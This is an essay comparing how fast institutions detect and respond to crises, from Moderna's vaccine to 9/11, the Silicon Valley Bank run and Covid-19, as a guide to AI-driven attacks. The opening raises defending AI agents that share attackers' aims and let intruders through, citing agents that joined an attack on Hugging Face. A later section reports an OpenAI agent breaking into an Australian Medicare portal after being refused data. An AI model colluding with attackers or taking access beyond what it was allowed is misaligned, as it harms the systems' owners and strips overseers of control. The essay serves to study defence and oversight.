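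Shared blind spots do less harm when defenders use AI to repair software in advance than when they use it to detect attacks. Attackers running the same model will tend to overlook the same flaws as the defenders. In detection, the similarity helps an AI attacker, which can work out what a system like itself would miss.

The other danger is that defending agents may share the attackers' aims. If training gave a model an unintended aim, every copy would have it, including the copies that guard the network. Those copies might let an intruder through without reporting it. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, since most of the agents using the message board joined in.

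But those agents had similar tasks, so helping one another seemed to serve each agent's own purpose, whereas a guard and an intruder have opposite tasks. Two copies of the chess engine Stockfish share all their code and still play to beat each other, because each picks moves that help its own side. Misaligned agents might behave similarly if each aimed only to raise its own score. They would be more likely to cooperate if they all aimed for the same change in the world, such as freedom from human control. Nobody knows which kind of aim is more likely in a future system. A few agents in the July attack did try to restrain the others.

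Defenders could avoid both dangers by relying on simple software, which has no aims, or on people, but neither can keep up with a fast attacker that changes its methods. Simple software is fast but can't adapt, and if people have to approve every step a defending agent takes, the response time goes back to hours. To keep up, the institution has to trust its AI with decisions that nobody has time to check.

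Defenders don't need to trust an AI as much when they use it for repairs before an attack. A programmer can check a reported flaw by running the input that is supposed to crash the program, so the report can be useful even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it. The programmer can't check a report that the program has no flaws this way.

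## The Moderna vaccine of 2020 and the steps that faster thinking does not shorten

An AI can write a software patch in 45 minutes, but users then take weeks to install it. Vaccines face a longer delay between design and use. In January 2020, the American company Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the same design more than eleven months later, on 18 December. Governments had strong reasons to hurry and were willing to pay, so the delays that remained are a good guide to what faster thinking can't easily remove.

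### Two days of design

Moderna gives the dates up to the shipment of the first batch, and its *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) gives the date of the first injection.

| Dates in 2020 | Step | Days | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | Design the vaccine | 2 | Thinking |
| 13 January to 7 February | Make the first batch | 25 | Physical |
| 7 to 24 February | Test and ship the batch | 17 | Physical |
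| 24 February to 16 March | Prepare the first trial and get permission | 21 | Institutional |
| 16 March to 27 July | Run small trials of safety and immune response | 133 | Physical and institutional |
| 27 July to 30 November | Run the large trial | 126 | Mostly statistical |
| 30 November to 18 December | FDA review | 18 | Institutional |

Distribution came afterwards. The United States needed about four more months to give half its adults a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

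The design may have taken less than two days. According to Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, the sequence appeared over a weekend, and Moderna's scientists started early on Monday 13 January and finalised the design that day. They had already agreed with government researchers to treat the new virus as a practice run, and they needed only its sequence, not a sample.

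Moderna and government scientists had also done much of the thinking in earlier years. By 2019, Moderna had tested similar vaccines against influenza and other viruses, according to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded it. Government scientists had used a related coronavirus to work out how to stabilise the protein that the body learns to recognise from the vaccine. These years of preparation made the quick decision possible, just as preparation helps chess masters play fast games with little loss of strength.

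Making and testing the first batch took 21 times as long as designing the vaccine. A standard sterility test alone takes 14 days, because staff must wait to see whether anything grows.

### Waiting for antibodies and infections

In the first small trial, volunteers received two injections 28 days apart. Moderna (2020) lists what the company needed before starting the large trial, including immune responses measured after the second injection, a safety report from another trial, and results from animals. A volunteer's body takes weeks to produce those responses, however quickly someone analyses the blood samples. But one volunteer needed far less than 133 days, and much of the remaining time went to recruiting people, raising the dose in stages and agreeing on plans with regulators.

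The large trial had 30,420 volunteers, and half received a placebo. As *From Bench to the Clinic* explains, the injections were again 28 days apart, and the researchers counted an illness only if it began at least 14 days after the second injection. No illness could therefore count toward the result until 42 days after a volunteer's first injection.

Then the researchers had to wait for people to catch Covid-19. Roughly,

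waiting time ≈ cases needed ÷ (volunteers on placebo × chance of falling ill per week)

Moderna planned its main analysis for 151 cases. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 15,000 people on placebo fell ill each week, reaching 151 cases would take about ten weeks, ignoring the few cases among vaccinated people. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve this wait but would not shorten the 42 days.

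Steeply rising infections across the United States sped up the count of cases. Moderna announced a first result on 16 November from 95 cases, and two weeks later it had 196. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 185 of the 196 people had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine. The two groups were the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 94 per cent of the illness (1 − 11/185).

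Even if the volunteers had caught the virus faster, the authorisation would probably not have come much sooner. The FDA had asked for at least two months of safety data after the second injection for half the volunteers, and Moderna reached that point only in late November.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl used an argument about processors in 1967 that also applies to projects like this one. Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes on steps that can be sped up, and that those steps become s times faster. The whole project then becomes S times faster, where

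S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A generous estimate for the vaccine would count the design, the preparation of the first trial and the FDA's review entirely as thinking. These steps took 41 of the 342 days, or 12 per cent. The table compares this share with the shares for projects that involve more thinking.

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Overall speedup if thinking takes no time |
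|---|---|---|
| 12% (the vaccine) | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Thinking 100 times faster would have brought the vaccine's authorisation forward from 18 December to about 7 November. Saving nearly six weeks is valuable in an epidemic, but it is a small gain for a hundredfold increase in speed. Infinitely fast thinking would have saved less than half a day more.

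Amdahl's law assumes that the project keeps the same steps in the same order. Most disagreement about how much AI could accelerate science, industry or war is about whether that assumption holds.

### Five limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects much larger gains than the vaccine suggests. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He lists five things that would still limit it.

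Cells, animals and hardware take time to test however fast an agent thinks, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the need for people's consent also impose constraints. Nothing can break the laws of physics, such as the limit on how fast a signal can travel.

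Amodei nevertheless guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speedup. If thinking became 100 times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would allow that speedup only if thinking took up about 91 per cent of the original time, a far larger share than it did in the vaccine project.

Amodei expects most of the tenfold speedup to come from having better ideas sooner and pursuing many of them at once, rather than from making every project ten times shorter. He still expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish. His example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. They had known about that system since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Few experiments need 25 years, so much of the delay probably came from nobody having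 the idea. Faster or better thinking could shorten such gaps even if testing an idea took as long as before.

A commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks he describes can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, but he doubts that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time.

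### Forty years of electric motors

An invention is of little use until people adopt it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that adoption will take decades for AI, as it did for electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came only after owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

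They also expect slow progress wherever mistakes are costly. The program AlphaZero took only hours to teach itself to play chess better than any human, because it could lose millions of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

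*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. For example, an AI system might help its owner redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do.

The argument about slow adoption is also weaker when the user is an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their 2025 essay. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that attackers can cause harm without going through organisational adoption. A criminal group can start using a new system the day it gets access, while a hospital has to train staff, satisfy its regulator and protect its patients before relying on one.

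### Overlapping, predicting and skipping

Moderna saved months by starting some steps before it had finished others. In April 2020, the US government promised it up to $483 million. On 1 May, nearly three months before the large trial began, Moderna agreed with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza to aim for up to a billion doses a year. Almost six million doses were therefore ready to ship when the FDA authorised the vaccine, though they would have been worthless if the trial had failed. This approach works only when a step doesn't need the result of an earlier one. Moderna could build a production line before it knew whether the vaccine worked, but it couldn't measure the response to a second injection before giving the first.

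Better predictions can remove a step. During the large trial, researchers measured volunteers' antibodies 28 days after the second injection. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination* describes how they used these measurements to study which antibody levels were associated with protection. That kind of evidence lets regulators judge an updated vaccine without waiting for thousands of people to be exposed to the virus. On 30 June 2022, the FDA asked manufacturers to update their boosters for newer variants. It authorised the updated boosters on 31 August, relying on animal tests and on human trials of other versions. The update took two months, compared with eleven for the original vaccine.

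Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the original vaccines in about two months as well. He says approval took nine, which fits the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation. Two months after that injection, in mid-May 2020, Moderna had early antibody results from a handful of people and no evidence that the vaccine prevented illness. Approving Moderna's vaccine then would have turned out well. But the German company CureVac also made a vaccine from mRNA, the same kind of genetic molecule, and it too produced antibodies in early trials. In its large trial, it prevented only about 48 per cent of illness, perhaps partly because it faced newer variants. A very capable AI might have predicted the difference, but much of the data it would have needed did not exist in May 2020.

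An organisation that ignores law or consent can skip institutional steps. Scientists could have tested vaccines within weeks by deliberately infecting people, and some proposed doing so with volunteers. A government could do the same to prisoners without their consent. Amodei assumes in his list that the AI respects such limits, and he acknowledges that an AI with other aims might not.

Approving a vaccine early didn't help Russia vaccinate its people sooner than the United States. The Russian government approved Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before the large trial began. This was four months before the FDA authorised any Covid-19 vaccine, but Russia didn't begin mass vaccination until December, about when the United States did. Its factories struggled to produce enough doses, and many Russians didn't trust the vaccine. By the following summer, Russia had vaccinated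 a much smaller share of its people than the United States had.

### Robots that build robots

Physical steps might also become much faster if AI controlled the machines involved. Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, call this possibility an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), describe three phases. AI would first direct human workers, then run robots and factories that build more of themselves, and finally control machines that assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case that the economy could double every week, and how natural resources would limit growth.

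A thousandfold increase in economic output takes about ten doublings. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles every 15 years, so a thousandfold increase at that rate would take about 150 years. It would take about ten years if output doubled every year, and about ten weeks if it doubled every week.

Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in a few days, so weekly doubling is not physically absurd. But duckweed makes all its own parts from water, air and sunlight. A robot needs chips, and a chip factory takes years to build and relies on suppliers worldwide. If most parts of an economy could double in a week but chip factories needed three years, chip shortages would soon slow everything that depended on chips.

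An actor that overcame this bottleneck could win a war by outproducing everyone else. Factories and mines are hard to hide, but opponents might not have long to react. A country that had one-eighth of everyone else's industrial capacity and doubled its own every week would match them in three weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this industrial race, and whether one could win it after losing the race to build advanced AI. Authoritarian governments can often seize land and override objections more quickly, which shortens the institutional steps.

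### Attacks with little to build

An AI that needed new weapons or factories to defeat its enemies would face the delays that held up the vaccine, at least until robots could multiply quickly. Stealing data, committing fraud and sabotaging computer systems involve far fewer of these delays.

Amdahl's law allows a rough comparison between the vaccine and the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated. Unit 42 estimated that AI agents carried out the attack about 34 times as fast as people would have. That is possible only if the parts that agents could shorten, including the hours when people sleep, made up at least 97 per cent of the time people would have taken. For the vaccine, the parts that could be shortened made up 12 per cent of the time.

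Persuasion is slower than theft because people take time to read a message and reply, as some dataset owners did during the Hugging Face attack. But an AI can write to thousands of people at once and needs only a few to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, fraud seldom requires that kind of persuasion. For example, an accountant who pays a forged invoice believes the company owes the money.

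Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that superhuman speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where people need it, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system. This works well for reactors, partly because a reactor doesn't look for ways around its controls.

Defenders also depend on slow physical steps, which can give a fast attacker a lasting advantage. In a 2007 experiment, US government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator in a few minutes by sending commands to the switches that connected it to the grid. A power company may wait more than a year for a large new transformer, so a few minutes of sabotage could cause damage that lasts for months.

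In biology, attackers can skip some of the defenders' slowest steps. A group that released a dangerous virus would not need safety trials or anyone's approval, while the defenders might need most of a year to test a vaccine. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that biological attacks still require materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Defenders can make each of these harder to obtain before an attack begins, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

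Physical controls can also help defenders recover. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over power companies' computers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. Some control centres were still not working normally two months later, but customers had electricity because the substations still had manual switches.

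## How quickly governments responded to September 11, Covid-19 and Silicon Valley Bank

Ukraine's engineers could restore electricity by hand without waiting for ministers. In larger crises, a government usually has to make a decision first, and the time it has varies widely. On 11 September 2001, US officials had minutes to stop each hijacked airliner. When customers rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, regulators had about a day. Governments had weeks to respond to the first reports of Covid-19. Official inquiries have recorded who knew what and when, so we can separate how long officials took to detect each crisis from how long they took to decide and act.

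### Nine minutes' warning

Two organisations had to cooperate to stop the hijackers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, could follow the aircraft but had no fighters. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, had fighters but relied on the FAA to report a hijacking. The times below come from *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report.

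| Flight | Hijackers take over | Air defence hears of it | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 | none |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 | none |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 | none |

A controller in Boston lost contact with American 11 at 8:14 but did not suspect a hijacking, because radio failures were common. He changed his mind at about 8:25, when he heard a hijacker order the passengers not to move. The hijacker had probably meant to speak only to the cabin. Boston's staff reached air defence 13 minutes later. NORAD ordered two fighters to take off at 8:46, and they were in the air by 8:53, six minutes after American 11 hit the World Trade Center.

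If Boston's air traffic controllers had called air defence at 8:25 and everything else had taken as long as it did, the fighters would have taken off at about 8:40, some 245 kilometres from New York. They would have had to average about 2,200 kilometres an hour, close to their top speed, to arrive before the crash. The pilots would also have needed to know where to go, but the hijackers had switched off the transponder, which identifies an aircraft on radar.

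Boston's staff had already saved time by ignoring the official procedure, which required them to send a request up to FAA headquarters. Headquarters would then pass it to the Pentagon, where officials would seek approval from the defence secretary's office and send orders back down. NORAD's General Larry Arnold also saved time by telling his staff to launch the fighters and "get authorities later". The procedure was designed for hijackings in which the aircraft was easy to identify and the hijackers would not crash it deliberately, so the fighters were only supposed to follow five miles behind.

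Officials had much longer to find American 77, which flew for about 45 minutes after the hijackers took over. But its controller in Indianapolis didn't know about the other hijackings. When the aircraft disappeared from his screen, he concluded that it had suffered a serious failure and crashed, and his centre asked a rescue service to look for wreckage. In fact the aircraft had turned round, and it flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing.

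Meanwhile, the FAA mistakenly told air defence that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. NORAD sent fighters from Virginia after it, but a confusing flight plan took them out over the sea. They were about 240 kilometres away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. By 9:05, people in different FAA offices knew that two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center, that a hijacker had said "we have some planes", and that American 77 was missing. Nobody put these facts together in time, much as nobody at OpenAI connected the warnings about its agents in June and July 2026.

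### An order that never reached the pilots

Between 10:10 and 10:15 on the morning of September 11, an aide told Vice-President Dick Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington and asked for permission to attack it. According to his chief of staff, Cheney agreed in about the time a batter takes to decide to swing. But the aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania.

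The permission took another 16 to 21 minutes to reach the air defence centre that directed the fighters. The commanders there weren't sure what it meant and didn't pass it on. A faster decision by Cheney would have made no difference, because the pilots over Washington never received the permission. At 10:39 Cheney told the defence secretary, incorrectly, that they had. The 9/11 Commission estimates that if United 93 had kept flying, it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the permission arrived at the centre.

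The passengers of United 93 needed fewer steps to act on what they learned. Because their flight had left more than 25 minutes late, they heard about the World Trade Center attacks when they phoned their families, and they understood that the hijackers did not plan to land. According to one call, they voted on whether to fight. They attacked at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijackers took over, and the hijackers crashed the aircraft about 20 minutes' flight from Washington.

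FAA headquarters heard about the hijacking of United 93 at 9:34. At 9:49, a staff member there was asked whether to send fighters and answered, "Oh, God, I don't know." Nobody at headquarters requested them. The passengers could act without permission, and once they knew about the attacks in New York, they had little to lose by fighting. Some passengers on United 175 had also talked about storming the cockpit, but they had only about four minutes left.

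People well below the top made several other quick decisions that morning. Ed Ballinger, a United flight dispatcher, started warning his pilots about intruders on his own initiative at 9:19. He was responsible for 16 flights, so United 93 received the message only four or five minutes before its hijackers attacked. At about 9:42, Ben Sliney, a manager at the FAA's command centre, ordered every aircraft in the country to land. The order had no precedent, and some 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

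Giving such people more authority would have saved time but also been dangerous. At about 10:30, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot at what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Another group of fighters took off from a base near Washington without the president's knowledge, with orders that let the lead pilot decide whether to fire.

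### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served technology companies and their investors. Many of these customers knew one another, so word of trouble spread quickly, and they could move their money by phone or computer.

| March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money |
| Thursday 9, morning | The bank tells supervisors that its deposits are stable |
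| Thursday 9, during the day | Customers ask to withdraw $42 billion |
| Friday 10, morning | California's regulator closes the bank |
| Sunday 12 | The US government guarantees all the bank's deposits |

The state regulator, the DFPI (2023), reports that the withdrawal requests came within eight hours and amounted to about a quarter of all deposits. That is nearly $1.5 million a second. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* reports that Wachovia, a large bank that nearly failed in 2008, lost 4.4 per cent of its deposits over 19 days. Silicon Valley Bank therefore lost deposits about 100 times faster.

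Regulators noticed the problem within hours. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress he learned of it on Thursday afternoon, and the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, heard that evening, according to The Gazette. Barr's staff spent the night helping the bank pledge assets for emergency loans, National Mortgage News reports. They couldn't arrange enough loans, and the bank ended Thursday about $958 million short of cash. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank's managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on Friday.

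Regulators had worked "through the night" on a plan to close Silicon Valley Bank, according to S&P Global. The DFPI's *Order Taking Possession* (2023) states that the bank had failed to settle its payments with the Federal Reserve, could not pay what it owed, and was insolvent. Regulators often wait until the end of a Friday to close a bank, which gives them a weekend to find a buyer. Barr, Huizenga and Kim (2023), three members of Congress, asked why California had acted at the start of the day instead. Customers were about to withdraw $100 billion, so waiting until the evening would probably have meant refusing their payments all day.

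Closing Silicon Valley Bank did not stop the panic. The law protected deposits only up to $250,000, and about 88 per cent of the money in the bank was above that limit. Companies with large deposits at other banks now had reason to withdraw them. Before the government could guarantee the bank's deposits in full, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's had to vote in favour, and the treasury secretary had to agree after consulting the president. Officials completed these steps in roughly two days, according to the GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors. The FDIC (2023) told the Senate that both boards voted unanimously.

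The guarantee covered a second failed bank, Signature, and the Federal Reserve announced a new programme of emergency loans on the same day. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed in the following week. GAO thinks the guarantee probably helped but can't separate its effect from that of the loans. Another bank, First Republic, still lost more than half its deposits within about two weeks and failed on 1 May. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC had to recover from other banks.

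The regulators were far slower before the run. Silicon Valley Bank nearly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had failed its own tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals. Supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses, but a weak bank can survive for years, and no single test result required them to close it. When a member of Congress asked Barr why the Federal Reserve had not acted more forcefully earlier, he conceded that it was a fair point.

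### Covid-19 and the wait for proof

The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019, the day the city's health officials reported it. On 14 January, the WHO said Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. China confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January and locked down Wuhan three days later. A WHO committee met that week but split over whether to declare an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, when 98 cases were known in 18 countries outside China.

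An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared Covid-19 an international emergency about a week earlier than it did. The panel also criticised governments for waiting through most of February after the declaration. Three governments with access to the same international warnings responded very differently.

| | Taiwan | Italy | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known case | 21 January | 30 January | 31 January |
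| Early measure | Checks passengers from Wuhan from 31 December | Stops flights from China at the end of January | Tests and isolates suspected cases from January |
| First lockdown | None in 2020 | 11 towns on 23 February; whole country from 10 March | 23 March |
| Covid-19 deaths in 2020 | 7 | Over 70,000 | Over 70,000 |

After SARS, a disease related to Covid-19, hit Taiwan badly in 2003, its government wrote plans for future outbreaks, created a command centre that could direct several ministries, and kept stocks of masks. When the new virus appeared, officials boarded a few flights to check passengers before they knew whether it was dangerous, since the checks took little effort. By early February 2020 the government had barred almost all visitors from mainland China. Taiwan's low death toll can't be credited to speed alone, because it is also an island that could control its borders.

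Italy acted early at its airports but missed the virus spreading inside the country. Its rules reserved tests mainly for people with a link to China. On 20 February, a doctor in the northern town of Codogno tested a man with severe pneumonia who did not meet the official criteria, and found the first case of a local outbreak that had probably been growing for weeks. The government sealed off the affected towns within three days.

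On 16 March 2020, after watching Italy's hospitals fill up for more than two weeks, the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. It ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. A 2025 report by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48 per cent of those in the first wave.

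Delay is so harmful because the clearest evidence of an epidemic arrives late. A person who dies of Covid-19 typically caught it about three weeks earlier. If infections double every three and a half days, as they did at times in early March 2020, they double six times in three weeks, so 64 times as many people are catching the virus by the time that death appears in the statistics.

### Why ambiguous evidence is slow

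More information would have helped in each of these crises, but officials often had plenty of it and could not tell what it meant. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, explains why some evidence settles a question in seconds while weeks of other evidence don't:

new odds of a threat = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the threat is real ÷ chance of seeing it if it is not)

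Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 aircraft that stop answering the radio has been hijacked, and that a hijacked aircraft is ten times as likely to lose its transponder signal as one with an ordinary failure. A controller who has lost both radio contact and the transponder signal should then put the chance of a hijacking at only about 1 per cent. The controller in Indianapolis was in roughly this position with American 77. The controller in Boston needed no further evidence because he heard a hijacker's voice, which is almost impossible to explain in any other way.

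Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a threat is real doesn't change the odds that it is real, however often officials see it. Reports of pneumonia patients in Wuhan fitted both a virus that spread easily between people and one that people caught only from animals. The news of 20 January resolved that question, but British ministers still didn't know how far the virus had spread at home or how long people would obey restrictions. They could have acted without knowing, but a national lockdown is enormously expensive if the alarm is false, so they wanted much stronger evidence than Taiwan needed to check a few flights.

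The table compares how long officials took over each step. For Britain, detection ends when China confirmed that the virus spread between people.

| | Detect | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 11 minutes | 21 minutes, including calls | 7 minutes to take off |
| Closing Silicon Valley Bank | Several hours | Overnight | At once |
| Covid-19 in Britain | 20 days | 63 days | 3 days until the law took effect |

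The bank regulators decided quickly partly because they had a clear threshold: a bank has failed if it can't pay its debts when they fall due. California's commissioner already had the legal power to take over such a bank. The FDIC had closed hundreds of banks after the 2008 financial crisis, so its staff knew what to do from the start.

The guarantee was less routine, but it too rested on a power Congress had created in 1991. Officials had to decide whether to use it, but they didn't need a new law. Congress would have had one weekend to pass one in 2023. In 2008, when the Treasury asked for money to rescue the banks, lawmakers rejected the first version of the bill and took about two weeks to approve the money.

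The weekend also helped officials because the main US systems for large payments were closed until Monday. Customers could request withdrawals, but most of the money couldn't leave. The closure gave them a pause, much as a trading halt does for investors. If the run had begun on a Monday, officials would have had to prepare the guarantee while other banks were losing deposits.

Preparation helped the regulators respond quickly to Silicon Valley Bank, but they also had an easier task. A guarantee takes effect as soon as people believe it, whereas the fighter jets on September 11 had to fly to their targets. The bank's customers wanted their money back and weren't trying to defeat the government, so they had no reason to hurry once it promised to pay them. Officials facing hostile AI agents could not expect a promise to end the attack.

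### An e-mail to Medicare's operator

Australia's experience with an OpenAI agent shows how one government responded to an AI incident without a set threshold for acting or a rehearsed procedure. In June 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using documents a minister gave to parliament in November.

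| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI documents the break-in, by 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia on 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff notice the e-mail on 11 September | 1½ days |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline on 15 September | 4 days |
| Total | about 89 days |

The break-in happened at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI told the government 83 days later. It had found the incident only because it began reviewing old tests after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

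The agent's speed made no difference, because an attacker who took two months to do the same thing would also have finished before anybody at Services Australia knew. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the company's e-mail (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

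The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Services Australia therefore rated the incident's impact "low", and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after the e-mail. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in the year, learned of it the same day. One of the minister's staff had suggested contacting the institute the following Monday because "we will get asked when they were advised".

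The rating was probably right about the data, but it took little account of how the agent had behaved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A rule sending every unauthorised break-in by an AI agent straight to the national cyber security office would have avoided most of the nine days but few of the 89, because OpenAI was responsible for 83.

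Kwon said OpenAI also delayed because it had hoped to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and so wrote to technical contacts, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI now says it will notify victims even when it has only partial information.

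### Official reactions in 2026

Once senior politicians knew, the government moved faster. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, five days after his office learned of it. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, which, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The minister responsible asked staff to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected site. A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October, and the government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

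The first official account was too reassuring. In September, the deputy prime minister said that the agents' visits to three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government sites. The US military's early account of 11 September was also too reassuring, claiming 47 minutes' warning of United 93 when there had been none. An institution that studies a false timeline may spend money speeding up the wrong step.

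Australia is considering making companies report such incidents, and OpenAI supports the idea. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for such models allows five days to report a serious cyber breach. Neither would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, and the Medicare case might have been too minor to be covered by either.

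A deadline of this kind starts only when the company knows what happened. If OpenAI had been required to inform Australia within 15 days of documenting the break-in, the e-mail would have arrived on 27 August instead of 10 September, cutting the 83 days to 69. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI documented the break-in requires faster detection, and searching old records is a slow and expensive way to achieve that. OpenAI has said it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of about 50 petabytes of data. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

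Monitoring agents while they run works much better. OpenAI told the committee that it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one misuses the internet. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours, about 40 times sooner than in the Medicare case, and the state did not have to detect the hack itself. But such a warning depends on the agent's owner wanting the victim to know, and a criminal group using the same agent would not have given one.

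## Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the fait accompli

In February 2014, Russian troops began taking over Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea with about two million people. Ukraine's leaders knew within a day and decided not to fight. Russia annexed Crimea 19 days after its soldiers seized the regional parliament. Political scientists call this kind of gain a fait accompli, in which one side takes something limited before the other can respond, and the other must then accept the loss or escalate.

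### From the parliament to annexation

Protests in Kyiv drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power on 22 February, and politicians who wanted closer ties with the West replaced him. Russia already kept a fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, under an agreement that also let it bring in more troops. The RAND study *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017) dates the first movements of elite Russian units to 22 and 23 February. It is also the source for most of the Russian actions described below.

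| 2014 | Russia and its allies in Crimea | Ukraine and Western governments |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | About 50 special forces soldiers, posing as local militia, seize the parliament | Ukraine's new prime minister takes office |
| 28 February | Attack helicopters arrive; troops take Simferopol airport | Ukraine's security council rejects martial law |
| 1 to 2 March | Russia's parliament authorises force; ships bring more troops | Ukraine puts its armed forces on alert |
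| 4 March | President Vladimir Putin denies having soldiers in Crimea or plans to annex it | Western governments urge caution and look for a negotiated way out |
| 6 March | Regular army units start to arrive with artillery; Crimea's parliament brings its referendum forward to 16 March | The United States authorises sanctions |
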